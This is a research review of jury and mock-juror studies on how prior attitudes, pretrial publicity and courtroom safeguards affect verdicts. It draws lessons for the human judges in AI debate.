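Ellsworth noticed that most juries are not unanimous on their first ballot, even though all the jurors in a trial hear the same evidence. The evidence can't explain that split, so differences between jurors must matter. Some commentators had concluded that the evidence decides cases and that these differences hardly matter, because stable traits explain so little of the variance in verdicts.

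Some of those differences are accidental. A juror may sleep badly and miss part of the testimony, or the victim may remind them of someone they distrust. Others come from attitudes that matter only to the facts of one case, which a general questionnaire would not cover. A debate judge who reads a short transcript has less opportunity to lose focus than a juror in a two-week trial, but could still be influenced by a chance personal association.

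In the experiment by Curley and colleagues, participants marked how guilty the defendant seemed on a 14-centimetre line 11 times during each of the two murder cases, and the analysis used only the last mark from each case. Their questionnaire score, the order of the evidence and the choice of case together explained 7% of the variance in the final marks. Adding a personal baseline for each participant raised this to 41%. People who rated one defendant as more guilty tended to rate the other as more guilty too, to a degree that their questionnaire answers did not predict. Part of this may only reflect how people like to mark a line. Still, it suggests that a judge's past verdicts could reveal leanings that the judge's stated attitudes do not.

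Ellsworth also tried to find out how an attitude turns into a verdict. The account starts from a model by Pennington and Hastie in which a juror does seven things, in no fixed order:

1. takes in what happens at the trial
2. builds a story of what happened in the case
3. decides which witnesses to believe
4. sets aside evidence that the court has ruled out
5. learns the legal definitions of the possible verdicts
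6. matches the story to one of those verdicts
7. compares their confidence in it with the standard of proof

Ellsworth proposed that attitudes to the death penalty belong to a set of related beliefs about crime, police and lawyers, which slightly influence jurors at several of these steps. Someone who favours the death penalty may trust the police officer a little more, find the prosecution's story more familiar and worry less about convicting an innocent person. These small effects sometimes add up to a different verdict.

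Ellsworth and colleagues tested whether people's attitudes to the death penalty affect which witnesses they believe. They showed 35 Californians a video of conflicting testimony. A police officer said that the defendant had disobeyed and then assaulted him at a rock concert. The defendant said that he had been orderly and that the officer had shouted racial slurs. Some viewers could vote for a death sentence in some cases, and others never would. The first group gave answers more favourable to the prosecution on all 16 questions about the testimony. They were also more likely to infer that the defendant had been in trouble with the police before, which neither witness had mentioned.

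Attitudes to the death penalty had a correlation of 0.60 with an overall score for how viewers read the evidence, compared with a typical correlation of about 0.2 with verdicts. With only 35 viewers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8, but that whole range is above 0.2. The difference makes sense because two jurors can read the testimony very differently and still both vote to convict.

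The leaning also showed in what jurors said to each other. In a larger experiment, 216 mock jurors watched a re-enactment of a murder trial and then deliberated for an hour. Of the 30 who would never impose the death penalty, 18 (60%) spoke mainly for the defence, compared with 84 (45%) of the other 186.

The standard of proof was harder to measure. When asked directly how certain they would have to be to convict, people who could impose the death penalty and people who never would both gave an average of about 86%. Ellsworth doubted that people could put a number on their own standard, so another experiment asked 29 people how much they would regret various mistakes, on a scale from 0 to 100. For convicting an innocent person of first-degree murder, those who could impose the death penalty averaged 69 and those who never would averaged 91. For acquitting a first-degree murderer, the averages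 were 74 and 72.

If jurors tried to minimise expected regret, they would convict once the probability of guilt exceeded their regret for a wrongful conviction divided by the sum of their regrets for a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal. This threshold is 48% for the first group and 56% for the second. Ellsworth sensibly declined to calculate exact thresholds from the ratings, since the results are far below the 86% that jurors state. The gap between the groups is more informative. It has the same effect on verdicts as changing the prior odds by about a third, and it did not appear when jurors stated their standard directly.

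Ellsworth found signs of all three mechanisms in the earlier Bayesian model: a different prior for each side's story, a different weight on each side's witnesses and a different standard of proof. These signs came from separate small experiments, so we can't tell how much each mechanism contributes to the correlation of 0.2. In a study of 463 students, *Pre-existing attitudes about the legal system* (Schmersal, 2009) found that attitudes influenced verdicts both directly and indirectly, which is also consistent with more than one mechanism.

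Ellsworth thinks jurors cannot detect the influence of their attitudes by introspection because it is spread over many small steps. They may feel they reasoned carefully and then be astonished, when deliberation begins, that anyone disagrees. A debate judge who sincerely promises to ignore their own views may be no better at noticing when those views affect their decision.

### Real juries and the trial judges beside them

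In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel compared judges' and juries' decisions in the same real trials by asking 555 trial judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that went to a jury. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the exercise with more than 300 trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Both studies counted half of hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals.

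| | Kalven and Zeisel, 1950s | Eisenberg and colleagues, 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the trial judge convicts | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because juries and trial judges both convict most of the time. If they had convicted at these overall rates but without regard to each other or to the case, they would still have agreed in about 61% of trials. Agreement also varied between courts, from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix, though different kinds of case may reach trial in different cities.

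Agreement between the jury and the trial judge also doesn't measure accuracy, because a case in which both convict an innocent person counts as agreement. The right answer in a real trial is rarely known, so when they disagree, we can't tell which of them was swayed by a leaning. Debate experiments on questions with known answers have an advantage here because the judges' decisions can be checked.

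When the trial judge and jury disagreed, the judge was usually harsher. Eisenberg and colleagues attribute this mainly to different standards of proof. They asked judges and jurors to rate the evidence for conviction from 1 (weakest) to 7 (strongest). In cases that trial judges rated 4, they would have convicted 65% of the time, while juries convicted about half the time. In cases they rated 5, trial judges would have convicted over 90% of the time, and juries convicted nearly 80% of the time.

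This conflicts with what judges and jurors say about their own standards. In an older survey that Eisenberg and colleagues cite, trial judges put "beyond reasonable doubt" at 89% certainty and jurors put it at 79%, which should have made juries more likely to convict. That is another reason not to rely on stated standards. Some of the gap between juries and trial judges may also come from different priors, since a judge who has seen hundreds of guilty defendants may begin each trial more suspicious.

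### When the evidence is balanced

Kalven and Zeisel asked the trial judges to explain each disagreement with the jury. In Farrell and Givelber's summary, the judges attributed 54% of disagreements to different views of the evidence and another 40% to jurors' feelings about the defendant or the law. The two often occurred together. Kalven and Zeisel proposed what became known as the liberation hypothesis, that close evidence frees jurors to follow their sentiments, which then settle their doubts about the evidence. They had little support for it, because the explanations were entirely trial judges' guesses about what jurors had been thinking.

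The later data allow a better check, using ratings of the evidence from both sides. These are the rates of disagreement that follow from the counts in Eisenberg and colleagues:

| Evidence for conviction | Disagreement, by the trial judge's rating | Disagreement, by the jury's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 of 26 cases (19%) | 11 of 29 cases (38%) |
| Medium | 45 of 149 cases (30%) | 47 of 149 cases (32%) |
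| Strong | 16 of 113 cases (14%) | 5 of 97 cases (5%) |

Disagreement is highest for moderately strong evidence when the trial judge rates its strength, as the hypothesis predicts, but highest for weak evidence when the jury rates it. The trial judges' ratings are more trustworthy because they were given before the verdict was known. Jurors gave theirs afterwards, and a jury that had just acquitted someone had a reason to remember the evidence as weak. However, Farrell and Givelber analysed the same trials and found that factors outside the law influenced trial judges as well as juries, so the trial judges' ratings are not a neutral measure either.

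Reskin and Visher (1986), in *The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions*, tested the hypothesis on individual jurors. They interviewed 331 people who had served in 38 sexual assault trials in Indianapolis and asked each how guilty they had thought the defendant was before deliberation. Observers in court had recorded four kinds of hard evidence: a recovered weapon, an injury to the victim, an eyewitness and other physical evidence. Reskin and Visher called a case strong if the prosecution had at least two of these, and weak otherwise.

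Five influences that should have been irrelevant, including whether the defendant had a job, what the juror thought of the victim's character and whether the juror was tough on crime, together explained 6% of the variance in jurors' opinions in strong cases and 42% in weak ones. Most of this increase came from how jurors reacted to the people involved, and very little came from their general leanings. Having a job made no difference to a defendant's guilt rating in strong cases, but lowered it by about one point on a four-point scale in weak ones. The effect of a juror being tough on crime was small in both, with a standardised coefficient of 0.06 in strong cases and 0.13 in weak ones. Across all the cases, being tough on crime had a simple correlation of 0.16 with the guilt rating, close to the figure for attitudes to the death penalty.

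In 2009, Dennis Devine and others ran a larger field test, surveying jurors, trial judges and lawyers from nearly 200 criminal trials. According to Temple Law's *The Liberating Properties of Weaker Evidence*, several outside influences correlated strongly with the verdict in ambiguous cases, where the prosecution's evidence was moderately strong. Farrell and Givelber identify these influences as the seriousness of the charge, the complexity of the trial and pretrial publicity, and report that they mattered only when the evidence was weak or ambiguous. The defendant's race and attractiveness had no measurable effect, however strong or weak the evidence was. The test therefore supports the general pattern but provides little evidence about jurors' own attitudes.

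Jurors' attitudes can affect verdicts more in close cases even if jurors never abandon the evidence. Suppose a leaning doubles the odds that a juror will vote to convict, whatever the case. Where half of neutral jurors would convict, 67% of those with the leaning would, adding 17 votes in every hundred. Where 95% of neutral jurors would convict, the leaning adds only about two. A fixed prior, or a fixed difference in the standard of proof, is enough to make jurors appear "liberated" from the evidence in close cases. A judge whose leaning has no visible effect on easy questions may therefore still be swayed by it on hard ones.

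This is a problem for debate because people want to use it on questions that are too hard for them to check. If two equally skilled debaters make both answers look plausible, many debates will be more like the weak cases in Indianapolis than the strong ones.

### Who happened to be on the jury

Jurors' leanings can affect their individual votes without changing the jury's verdict. According to Devine and colleagues, Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and found that the first-ballot majority won over 90% of the time. Ellsworth thinks this figure is too high, partly because jurors may later remember having agreed with the verdict all along. In one set of mock juries, the initial minority won more than a quarter of the time. By either figure, the first-ballot majority usually wins, so a leaning that shifts a few early votes can change the verdict.

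The cleanest test of this compares juries that differ by chance. Lawyers influence who sits on a jury but have little control over who turns up at the courthouse on a given day. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson used this daily variation in their 2012 study of felony trials in two mostly white Florida counties. When the pool of potential jurors was entirely white, juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the pool included at least one Black person, the gap disappeared. However, race is a rough stand-in for what jurors believe, and the study does not show which verdicts were correct.

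*A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition, Trial Outcomes, and Attorney Preferences* (Lehmann and Smith, 2013) used the same four courts as Eisenberg and colleagues and compared jurors who had heard the same case. Before deliberation, richer and more religious jurors were more favourable to the prosecution, and Black jurors were more favourable to the defence. Verdicts showed the same pattern. The comparison is less clean than the one from Florida because lawyers had already removed some potential jurors, although Lehmann and Smith adjusted for the trial judge's view of the evidence and of the lawyers' skill.

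They describe the effects of jury composition as small compared with the effect of the evidence. They estimate that replacing four Black jurors out of twelve with jurors of other races, or raising every juror's income by about 40%, would reduce acquittals as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in the strength of the evidence. Neither effect seems especially small. Two people called for jury service can easily differ in income by 40%, and their incomes have no bearing on whether the defendant is guilty.

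A group's average leaning also does not reliably predict verdicts. Before deliberation, women in these trials leaned slightly towards the prosecution on some questions, but juries with more women reached slightly more lenient verdicts.

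## Laboratory experiments on how a prior changes the reading of evidence

A judge may count a prior once, alongside the arguments, or let it change what each argument seems to prove. Strong arguments can outweigh a prior that the judge counts once, but they help much less if the prior makes the judge misread each one. Psychologists have looked for this misreading by giving the same evidence to people with opposite views.

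### Biased assimilation

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Lord and colleagues swapped the two methods for half the students, so neither conclusion always came with the better method. Each side still thought the study it agreed with was better conducted and more convincing. Psychologists call this *biased assimilation*. After reading the mixed evidence, the students also reported that their views had become more extreme.

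Lord and colleagues accepted that it can be reasonable to distrust a study that contradicts a well-founded belief. They objected that the students, after discounting evidence because of their belief, used that evidence to strengthen the belief.

This amounts to counting the prior twice. A judge who is 80% sure of the false answer and hears a case that favours the true one by 3 to 1 should end up 57% sure of the false answer. If the judge also lets the prior odds of 4 to 1 affect how strong the case seems, the case will appear to favour the false answer by 4 to 3. The judge then ends at odds of 16 to 3, or 84%, and is more confident in the false answer after hearing a good argument for the true one.

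Later experiments suggest that such reversals are uncommon. The students in the 1979 study had only reported how they thought their views had changed. When Arthur Miller and colleagues measured attitudes directly before and after the reading in 1993, they again found biased ratings but little sign that attitudes had become more extreme. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large survey experiments, one of them modelled on the 1979 study, and randomly assigned people to read different evidence. On average, people on both sides moved towards the evidence they read. So a judge whose prior opposes a good argument will probably rate it too low, but the argument should still move the judge in the right direction.

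### Reading testimony in favour of the current leader

Judges without a strong prior can also misread evidence. *Predecisional distortion* is the habit of interpreting each new piece of evidence in favour of whichever side is currently ahead. In 2001, Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo tested for it in mock jurors, who read a case one piece at a time. After each piece, the jurors rated which side it favoured, then which side was leading and how confident they were. Distortion is how far a juror's rating of a piece leans towards the current leader, compared with ratings of the same piece by people who have no favourite. Carlson and Russo found it in students and, more strongly, in people who had been called for jury service.

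Small misreadings of evidence can add up over a debate. Suppose a judge starts 55% sure of one answer and hears six neutral speeches, the number in the debate format used by Khan and colleagues. If the judge reads each speech as favouring the leading answer by 1.2 to 1, the judge ends up 78% sure. Because a judge's prior determines which debater is ahead before anyone has spoken, even a weak prior could have a large effect in this way.

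### Fitting the evidence to a story

Pennington and Hastie's model gives a different account of how prior beliefs affect jurors' decisions. According to the model, jurors build a story of what happened and match it to a verdict. They prefer a story that covers most of the evidence, is consistent and complete, and seems plausible, and they are more confident when no other story does as well. Jurors use their prior beliefs mainly to judge plausibility, by comparing the story with how they think such events usually go. People also use prior beliefs to fill gaps, as when some of Ellsworth's viewers inferred a history of trouble with the police that neither witness had mentioned.

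Pennington and Hastie tested the importance of stories in 1988 by changing only the order of the evidence in a murder case. Some mock jurors received one side's evidence in the order the events happened and the other side's in the order witnesses might testify. 78% convicted when the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, compared with 31% when the defence's did. An effect this large suggests that an honest debater with accurate but disconnected facts could lose to a liar with a tidy narrative. However, the experiment did not vary what jurors believed beforehand, so it supports the part of the model about stories more directly than the part about priors.

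### Belief and quality in everyday arguments

Experiments on short political arguments come closest to a debate judge's task of reading arguments. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, compared how much people's beliefs and the quality of an argument affect how good they think it is. Participants first rated eight claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S.", from extremely false to extremely true. They then rated the quality of one argument about each claim. The good arguments offered statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

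Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports that in the first of three experiments, agreement with the claim affected participants' ratings of the arguments roughly three times as much as the quality of the argument did. Participants might have felt pressure to be consistent with beliefs they had just stated, so in the second experiment half of them rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, and the results were the same. The third experiment included arguments that mixed evidence for and against their own conclusion. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants on each side preferred the version whose conclusion they favored, which is hard to explain by any difference in the evidence.

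The figure of three depends on what is being compared. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 152 Americans. On a six-point quality scale, good arguments scored 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority and 0.79 points higher than inconsistent arguments. Ratings changed by about 0.325 points with each step on the seven-point belief scale, so people at opposite ends would differ by 1.95 points, a third more than the largest effect of argument quality. People only two steps apart would differ by about 0.65 points, less than half that effect. In these experiments, argument quality matters less than strong beliefs but more than mild ones.

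Belief and argument quality also seemed to affect ratings separately. People who disagreed with a conclusion rated all the arguments for it lower, but they preferred the good ones by about the same margin as people who agreed. In an earlier analysis, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) even found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad ones, although this result appeared only when the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories. Neither result suggests that a strong belief stops people from recognizing a good argument. This is encouraging for debate, because an honest debater should gain by arguing well even when the judge initially disagrees.

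One possible explanation is that an agreeable argument reminds readers of other points in its favour, which they then credit to the argument itself. If so, readers should remember agreeable points that the argument never made. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, gave 112 people a surprise memory test after they had rated the arguments. Belief again moved the ratings more than quality did, by 1.2 points against 0.68, but it did not affect memory in the consistent way this explanation requires. However, the arguments were only 75 words long, and memory might matter more in a 900-word debate because the judge has more to remember.

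None of these experiments asked participants to pick a winner. The best evidence on that comes from debate.org, a website where members argued in rounds and readers voted. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 of its debates and tried to predict individual votes. They looked at political debates between a liberal and a conservative, and at voters who identified as one or the other. Guessing that voters would give more points to the debater who shared their ideology was right 80.4% of the time. Predictions from features of the debate's language, such as politeness, rhetorical questions and citations, were right 59.6% of the time, and always guessing the more common result was right 50.9%.

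Counts of polite words and question marks do not measure the quality of an argument, but Durmus and Cardie also calculated the highest accuracy that any prediction from the text alone could reach. Such a prediction has to be the same for every voter in a debate, and voters in the same debate often disagreed, so it could be right at most 75.35% of the time. Ideology predicted political votes more accurately than this, and therefore better than any measure of the text could.

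The gap was much smaller among people who changed their minds. Durmus and Cardie looked at voters whose stance had changed in debates on religion, for example between an atheist and a Christian, and tried to predict which debater had convinced them. Shared religion and language each gave 65.37% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for always guessing the more common side. Voters on Debate.org could look up the debaters' profiles, so some of them may have been rewarding an ally whatever the arguments, but two copies of the same AI model have no religion or party for a judge to side with, unless the judge infers one from the answer each defends.

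### A prior planted at random

People who disagree about abortion or religion also differ in what they know and whom they trust, so it is hard to tell whether the belief itself caused the difference in their ratings. Researchers who study pretrial publicity avoid this problem by randomly assigning mock jurors to read damaging news about a defendant, favourable news or something unrelated, and then showing them all the same trial.

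The standard meta-analysis, cited in a 2014 overview in The Jury Expert, is by Steblay and colleagues (1999). They combined 44 tests with 5,755 participants and found an average correlation of 0.16 between negative publicity and judgements of guilt. In a close case, this means that about 58 of every hundred jurors who read the damaging news would vote to convict, compared with 42 of every hundred who did not read it. The effect was larger when the publicity came from a real case, when it contained several damaging points, when the participants were potential jurors rather than students, and when more time passed between the news and the judgement. Delay may increase the effect because people remember the accusation but forget where they read it.

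A later master's thesis at Purdue University, *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, combined 98 effects and found that unfavourable news made defendants seem more guilty and favourable news made them seem less so. The size of the effect depended on the type of crime, the medium, what the comparison group had read, and whether researchers measured individual jurors or whole juries. It also differed between published and unpublished studies, which is a reason to treat any single average with caution.

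Researchers can plant a prior in mock jurors to study how it affects their verdicts. Kerr (1994), in *Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors*, concluded that publicity biases verdicts but found far less direct evidence on why. Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough later provided some in *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*. Their mock jurors read news articles and, a week later, watched a videotaped murder trial. Both kinds of publicity changed the verdicts, how credible the defendant seemed, and the amount of predecisional distortion (biased reading of evidence before reaching a decision). In another study of deliberating mock jurors, which Palo Alto University summarises, a statistical analysis suggested that publicity affected guilt ratings by changing how jurors interpreted the evidence and how credible they found the defendant. Random assignment shows that publicity caused these changes,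 but not that misreading the evidence caused the verdict, since a juror who has already decided on guilt may interpret the evidence to match.

The same news can also push people in opposite directions. Locatelli (2011), in *Personal Beliefs and Public Print*, gave mock jurors one of four articles before they read the transcript of an assault trial. An article reporting a confession raised guilt ratings overall. An article about the defendant's criminal record raised them among people who thought a record was a sign of guilt, but lowered them among people who did not, at least under standard jury instructions. So a developer can't assume that giving all debate judges the same background briefing will give them the same prior.

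Critics doubt that publicity matters much in real courts. Jon Bruschke, whose views appear in Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, thinks claims of a strong effect are massively overstated. Locatelli cites an earlier study by Bruschke and Loges in which about 46% of federal first-degree murder trials over two years had received no publicity. *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014) addresses part of this criticism by using a real trial and comparing people who had come across the news coverage naturally with people assigned to read it. Publicity biased both groups in the direction of its slant. Heavy coverage is rare, which is a good reason not to worry about most trials, but this is less reassuring for AI debate, where most judges will have heard something about any controversial question.

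Courts can respond to pretrial publicity by instructing jurors or moving the trial, but showing jurors both sides may also reduce bias. In *Exposure to Both Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, Ruva, Dickman and Mayes had mock jurors read eight stories over 10 to 12 days. Mixing positive and negative stories reduced or removed the bias. Debate also gives the judge both sides, but only after the judge has formed a prior.

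News of a confession is evidence, and a sensible person who hears of one should think guilt more likely. Courts tell jurors to ignore such news to keep trials fair as well as accurate. All these experiments therefore measure how strongly a prior affects a verdict, but jurors who are influenced by it are not necessarily reasoning badly.

### How stronger evidence shrinks the prior's share

Norman Anderson's information integration theory offers a simple formula for combining a first impression with evidence, and Martin Kaplan applied it to jurors. The verdict is a weighted average:

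judgement = (*w*₀*s*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*w*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Here *s*₀ is the initial impression, for example on a scale from 0 (certainly innocent) to 100 (certainly guilty), and *w*₀ is its weight. Each piece of evidence has a value *s*, the position on the scale that it supports, and a weight *w*, which depends on how reliable and relevant the evidence seems.

Suppose two jurors start at 80 and 40, both give their initial impression a weight of 1, and the evidence has an average value of 20. The table shows their judgements as the total weight of the evidence grows. The last column shows the gap between their judgements if the first juror misreads the evidence as having an average value of 30.

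| Weight of evidence | Impression's share | Juror who starts at 80 | Juror who starts at 40 | Gap | Gap with misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 35 | 25 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 26 | 22 | 4 | 13 |

If both jurors read the evidence the same way, hearing more of it brings their views closer together. Kaplan and Lynn Miller reported this pattern in mock trials in 1978, where jurors' leanings mattered less when the evidence was more reliable. But if one juror misreads the evidence, the gap can never fall below 10 points, however much they hear. Biased assimilation and predecisional distortion are therefore more serious problems for debate than a prior that judges count only once, because longer debates and better quotations will not remove them.

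Even when a juror doesn't misread the evidence, a prior with a small share of the weight can decide the verdict. If the evidence points to 50 and has a weight of 9, the juror who starts at 80 ends at 53 and still leans towards guilt. Evidence pointing to 45 would change that juror's verdict at a weight of 9, but not at a weight of 3. Similarly, when the two sides of a debate are equally convincing, the judge's prior settles the verdict even if it carries only a tenth of the weight.

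Under Bayes' rule, any independent point in a debater's favour helps, but under the averaging formula a weak one can hurt. A juror who starts at 50 and hears one argument worth 90 moves to 70, if both have the same weight. A second argument worth 60, which also favours guilt, lowers the average to 67. If judges do average, an honest debater should leave out true but minor points.

### Whether expertise protects

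If ordinary readers mark down arguments they dislike, developers might hire debate judges with professional training. In the most relevant experiment, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016, *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*) gave two legal problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public, and measured their cultural values with a short questionnaire.

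In the first problem, the law banned leaving "junk" or "other debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people crossing illegally, and half read that they were construction workers building a border fence. Who the defendants were has no bearing on whether a water container is debris. Yet among members of the public with hierarchical and individualist values, 77% found that the aid workers had broken the law and 41% found that the construction workers had. Among those with egalitarian and communitarian values, the figures were 52% and 74%. The second problem concerned a police officer who leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre, which supported abortion in one version and opposed it in the other.

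Kahan and colleagues then estimated how much more likely people were to find a violation when that result suited their values:

| Group | Average effect, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | 16 to 28 |
| Law students | 12 | −2 to 26 |
| Lawyers | 2 | −12 to 16 |
| Trial and appeal judges | −5 | −17 to 7 |

The judges' results were 20 times more likely if the true effect was zero than if it was 10 points, but only 2.7 times more likely than if it was 5 points. Legal professionals were clearly less biased than the public on these problems, though the experiment can't rule out that they had a small bias.

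General intelligence is an unlikely explanation. Kahan and colleagues cite research in which people who were better at careful reasoning were more divided along cultural lines on issues such as climate change. Kahan and colleagues instead credit a trained habit of noticing which features of a case matter, which the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense". If they are right, testing candidates' reasoning ability would be a poor way to find neutral debate judges.

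The task was also easier than judging a debate in one respect, because the judges had to ignore a detail that was irrelevant to the question. A debate judge's false belief about the question bears on the answer, so the judge cannot set it aside. If the whole profession shared a mistaken habit, it would also have looked like consensus in this experiment.

Evidence from other professions is mixed. Jarrett (2016), in *How to evaluate an argument like a scientist*, describes research in which scientists judged arguments by their consistency and quality rather than by their own opinions. But in a 1993 study by Jonathan Koehler, scientists rated research more highly when it agreed with what they already believed. In 2012, Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues found that doctors distorted new information about a patient towards the diagnosis they currently favoured, as Carlson and Russo's mock jurors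 had done with testimony. The doctors were working in their own field, so expertise in a subject does not reliably prevent this distortion.

Legal training did not reduce the influence of cultural values outside the law. When Kahan and colleagues asked the same participants about the risks of climate change and legal marijuana, the judges and lawyers split along cultural lines much as the public did. A panel of trial judges might therefore read a statute neutrally but bring ordinary partisan priors to a debate about climate change.

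## Which courtroom safeguards reduce the effect of jurors' leanings

Courts question potential jurors and dismiss some, tell the rest to ignore certain information, and require them to deliberate until they agree. Psychologists have tested most of these safeguards on mock jurors, and many are less effective than courts assume.

A safeguard reduces the effect of jurors' leanings only if it narrows the gap in conviction rates between jurors who lean towards the prosecution and jurors who lean towards the defence. Suppose that in a close case 60% of the first group would convict and 40% of the second. A warning that lowers both figures by ten points changes verdicts, so an experiment comparing warned with unwarned jurors will find an effect. But the two groups are still twenty points apart, so the verdict depends as much as before on who is on the jury.

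### Asking jurors whether they can be fair

American jury selection begins with *voir dire*, in which the trial judge, the lawyers or both question potential jurors. The judge can remove anyone whose answers show that they can't be impartial, and there is no limit on these removals "for cause". Robertson, Yokum and Palmer (2019), in *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias*, explain that when a potential juror admits to a feeling or opinion about the case, courts usually ask whether they can set it aside and be fair. Someone who says yes will very probably stay.

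To answer accurately, a prospective juror has to notice the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust for it. They have to predict whether they will do all this before the trial begins, and they have to answer in a courtroom where everyone knows what a good citizen is expected to say.

Robertson and colleagues gave half of their mock jurors a very negative article about a defendant and the other half an irrelevant article. They then asked all the jurors about their impartiality, using questions from the US Supreme Court's guidance, and showed them a 32-minute medical malpractice trial. The negative article led to more verdicts against the defendant and higher damages. Yet its readers were no more likely than the other jurors to admit bias, and jurors who admitted bias were no more likely to find against the defendant than those who denied it. When the researchers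 excluded everyone who had admitted bias, as a court would, the article still raised damages dramatically.

In later experiments, Robertson and colleagues asked participants whether other people who had read the article would be biased. Participants readily said yes, but insisted that they themselves would not be. Asking about others avoids the problem that people want to look fair, but it might exclude too many people for a court to manage. People who had read the irrelevant article also expected bias in others, and the researchers could not confirm that the answers were any more accurate.

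They suggest that courts could instead exclude potential jurors based on facts about them, for example that they saw the news story, know one of the parties or once suffered the same injury. This seems a better rule because it doesn't rely on people knowing their own leanings, but it would miss leanings that have no obvious source.

Gordon, in *Improving the Accuracy of Juror Self-Reports of Bias*, tried to get potential jurors to assess their own bias more honestly by reducing the pressure on them to conform. Jurors who had read pretrial publicity still overwhelmingly said they could be impartial, and their verdicts still showed its influence.

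### Asking about specific attitudes

Questions about jurors' attitudes work better. In *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation*, Salerno, Campbell and colleagues (2021) ran three experiments with 2,041 online participants, each using a different civil case. One group answered no questions beforehand. A second answered minimal questions about their experience of the legal system and whether they considered themselves biased. A third answered extended questions about their attitudes to civil lawsuits, the kinds of people and companies involved, and the relevant laws.

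Most of the extended questions predicted verdicts or damages, but the minimal questions and demographic facts did not. This evidence is fairly strong because the sample was large and the cases covered an insurance dispute, a wrongful birth claim and a missed diagnosis. The result also fits the earlier finding that attitudes predict verdicts best when they closely relate to the disputed issue.

But Salerno and colleagues showed only that the answers contain useful information. They did not show that courts would get fairer verdicts by acting on it. Even good questionnaires predict verdicts only loosely, so any cut-off score will exclude many people who would have judged the case like anyone else.

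Who sees the answers also matters. An article in Judicature, a journal about the courts, argues for written questionnaires and for letting lawyers ask the questions, because lawyers who know more about potential jurors make better use of their challenges. That helps the lawyers' clients, but each lawyer wants a favourable jury rather than a neutral one.

### Getting a biased juror to promise fairness

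When potential jurors say they can't be impartial, trial judges often try to "rehabilitate" them by asking whether they could put their views aside and decide on the evidence and the law. Those who agree can serve.

Crocker and Kovera (2010), in *The Effects of Rehabilitative Voir Dire on Juror Bias and Decision Making*, gave biased and unbiased mock jurors either standard questioning or rehabilitation by a judge, then showed them a trial with an insanity defence. Rehabilitation changed their attitudes to the insanity defence and lowered their ratings of the defendant's guilt. It affected biased and unbiased jurors similarly, so the lower average rating partly reflects greater leniency among jurors who had no bias to correct.

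Salerno and colleagues tested rehabilitation in their civil cases and found that it did not weaken the link between jurors' attitudes and their verdicts, but did make jurors report being less biased. This is arguably worse than no effect, because a court that relies on jurors' self-reports loses whatever warning of bias they gave.

### Letting each side remove jurors

Lawyers can also use *peremptory challenges* to remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. Ford (2010), in *Modeling the Effects of Peremptory Challenges on Jury Selection and Jury Verdicts*, found that American defendants got from one to 25 challenges, depending on the state and the crime. Defenders of the practice usually argue that each side will remove the people most biased against it, leaving a jury of open-minded moderates.

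Hans Zeisel and Shari Diamond ran the most influential test of this in the 1970s. According to Ford, they assembled extra juries for twelve real criminal trials in Chicago. Half of the members were people the lawyers had struck, and half were drawn at random from potential jurors who had not gone through voir dire. These juries sat through the trials and deliberated, and Zeisel and Diamond used their votes to estimate how the real trials would have gone without any challenges.

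Lawyers' scores could range from −100, for striking the jurors most favourable to their own side, to +100, for striking the least favourable. Prosecutors averaged −0.5, so their challenges achieved almost nothing. Defence lawyers averaged +17, but with only twelve trials, that could easily be luck (Ford calculates a p-value of about 0.10).

Scores varied widely around the averages, from −61 to +62 for prosecutors and from −62 to +48 for defence lawyers. In two of the trials, the challenges lowered the probability of a guilty verdict by 30% and 72%, and both defendants were acquitted in what the trial judge considered verdicts "without merit". In one of them, the jury would have started out 8 to 4 for conviction if neither side had struck anyone, but it started out 8 to 4 for acquittal. Challenges are meant to remove the extremes from jury selection, but they made these verdicts depend on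 which lawyer guessed better about whom to strike.

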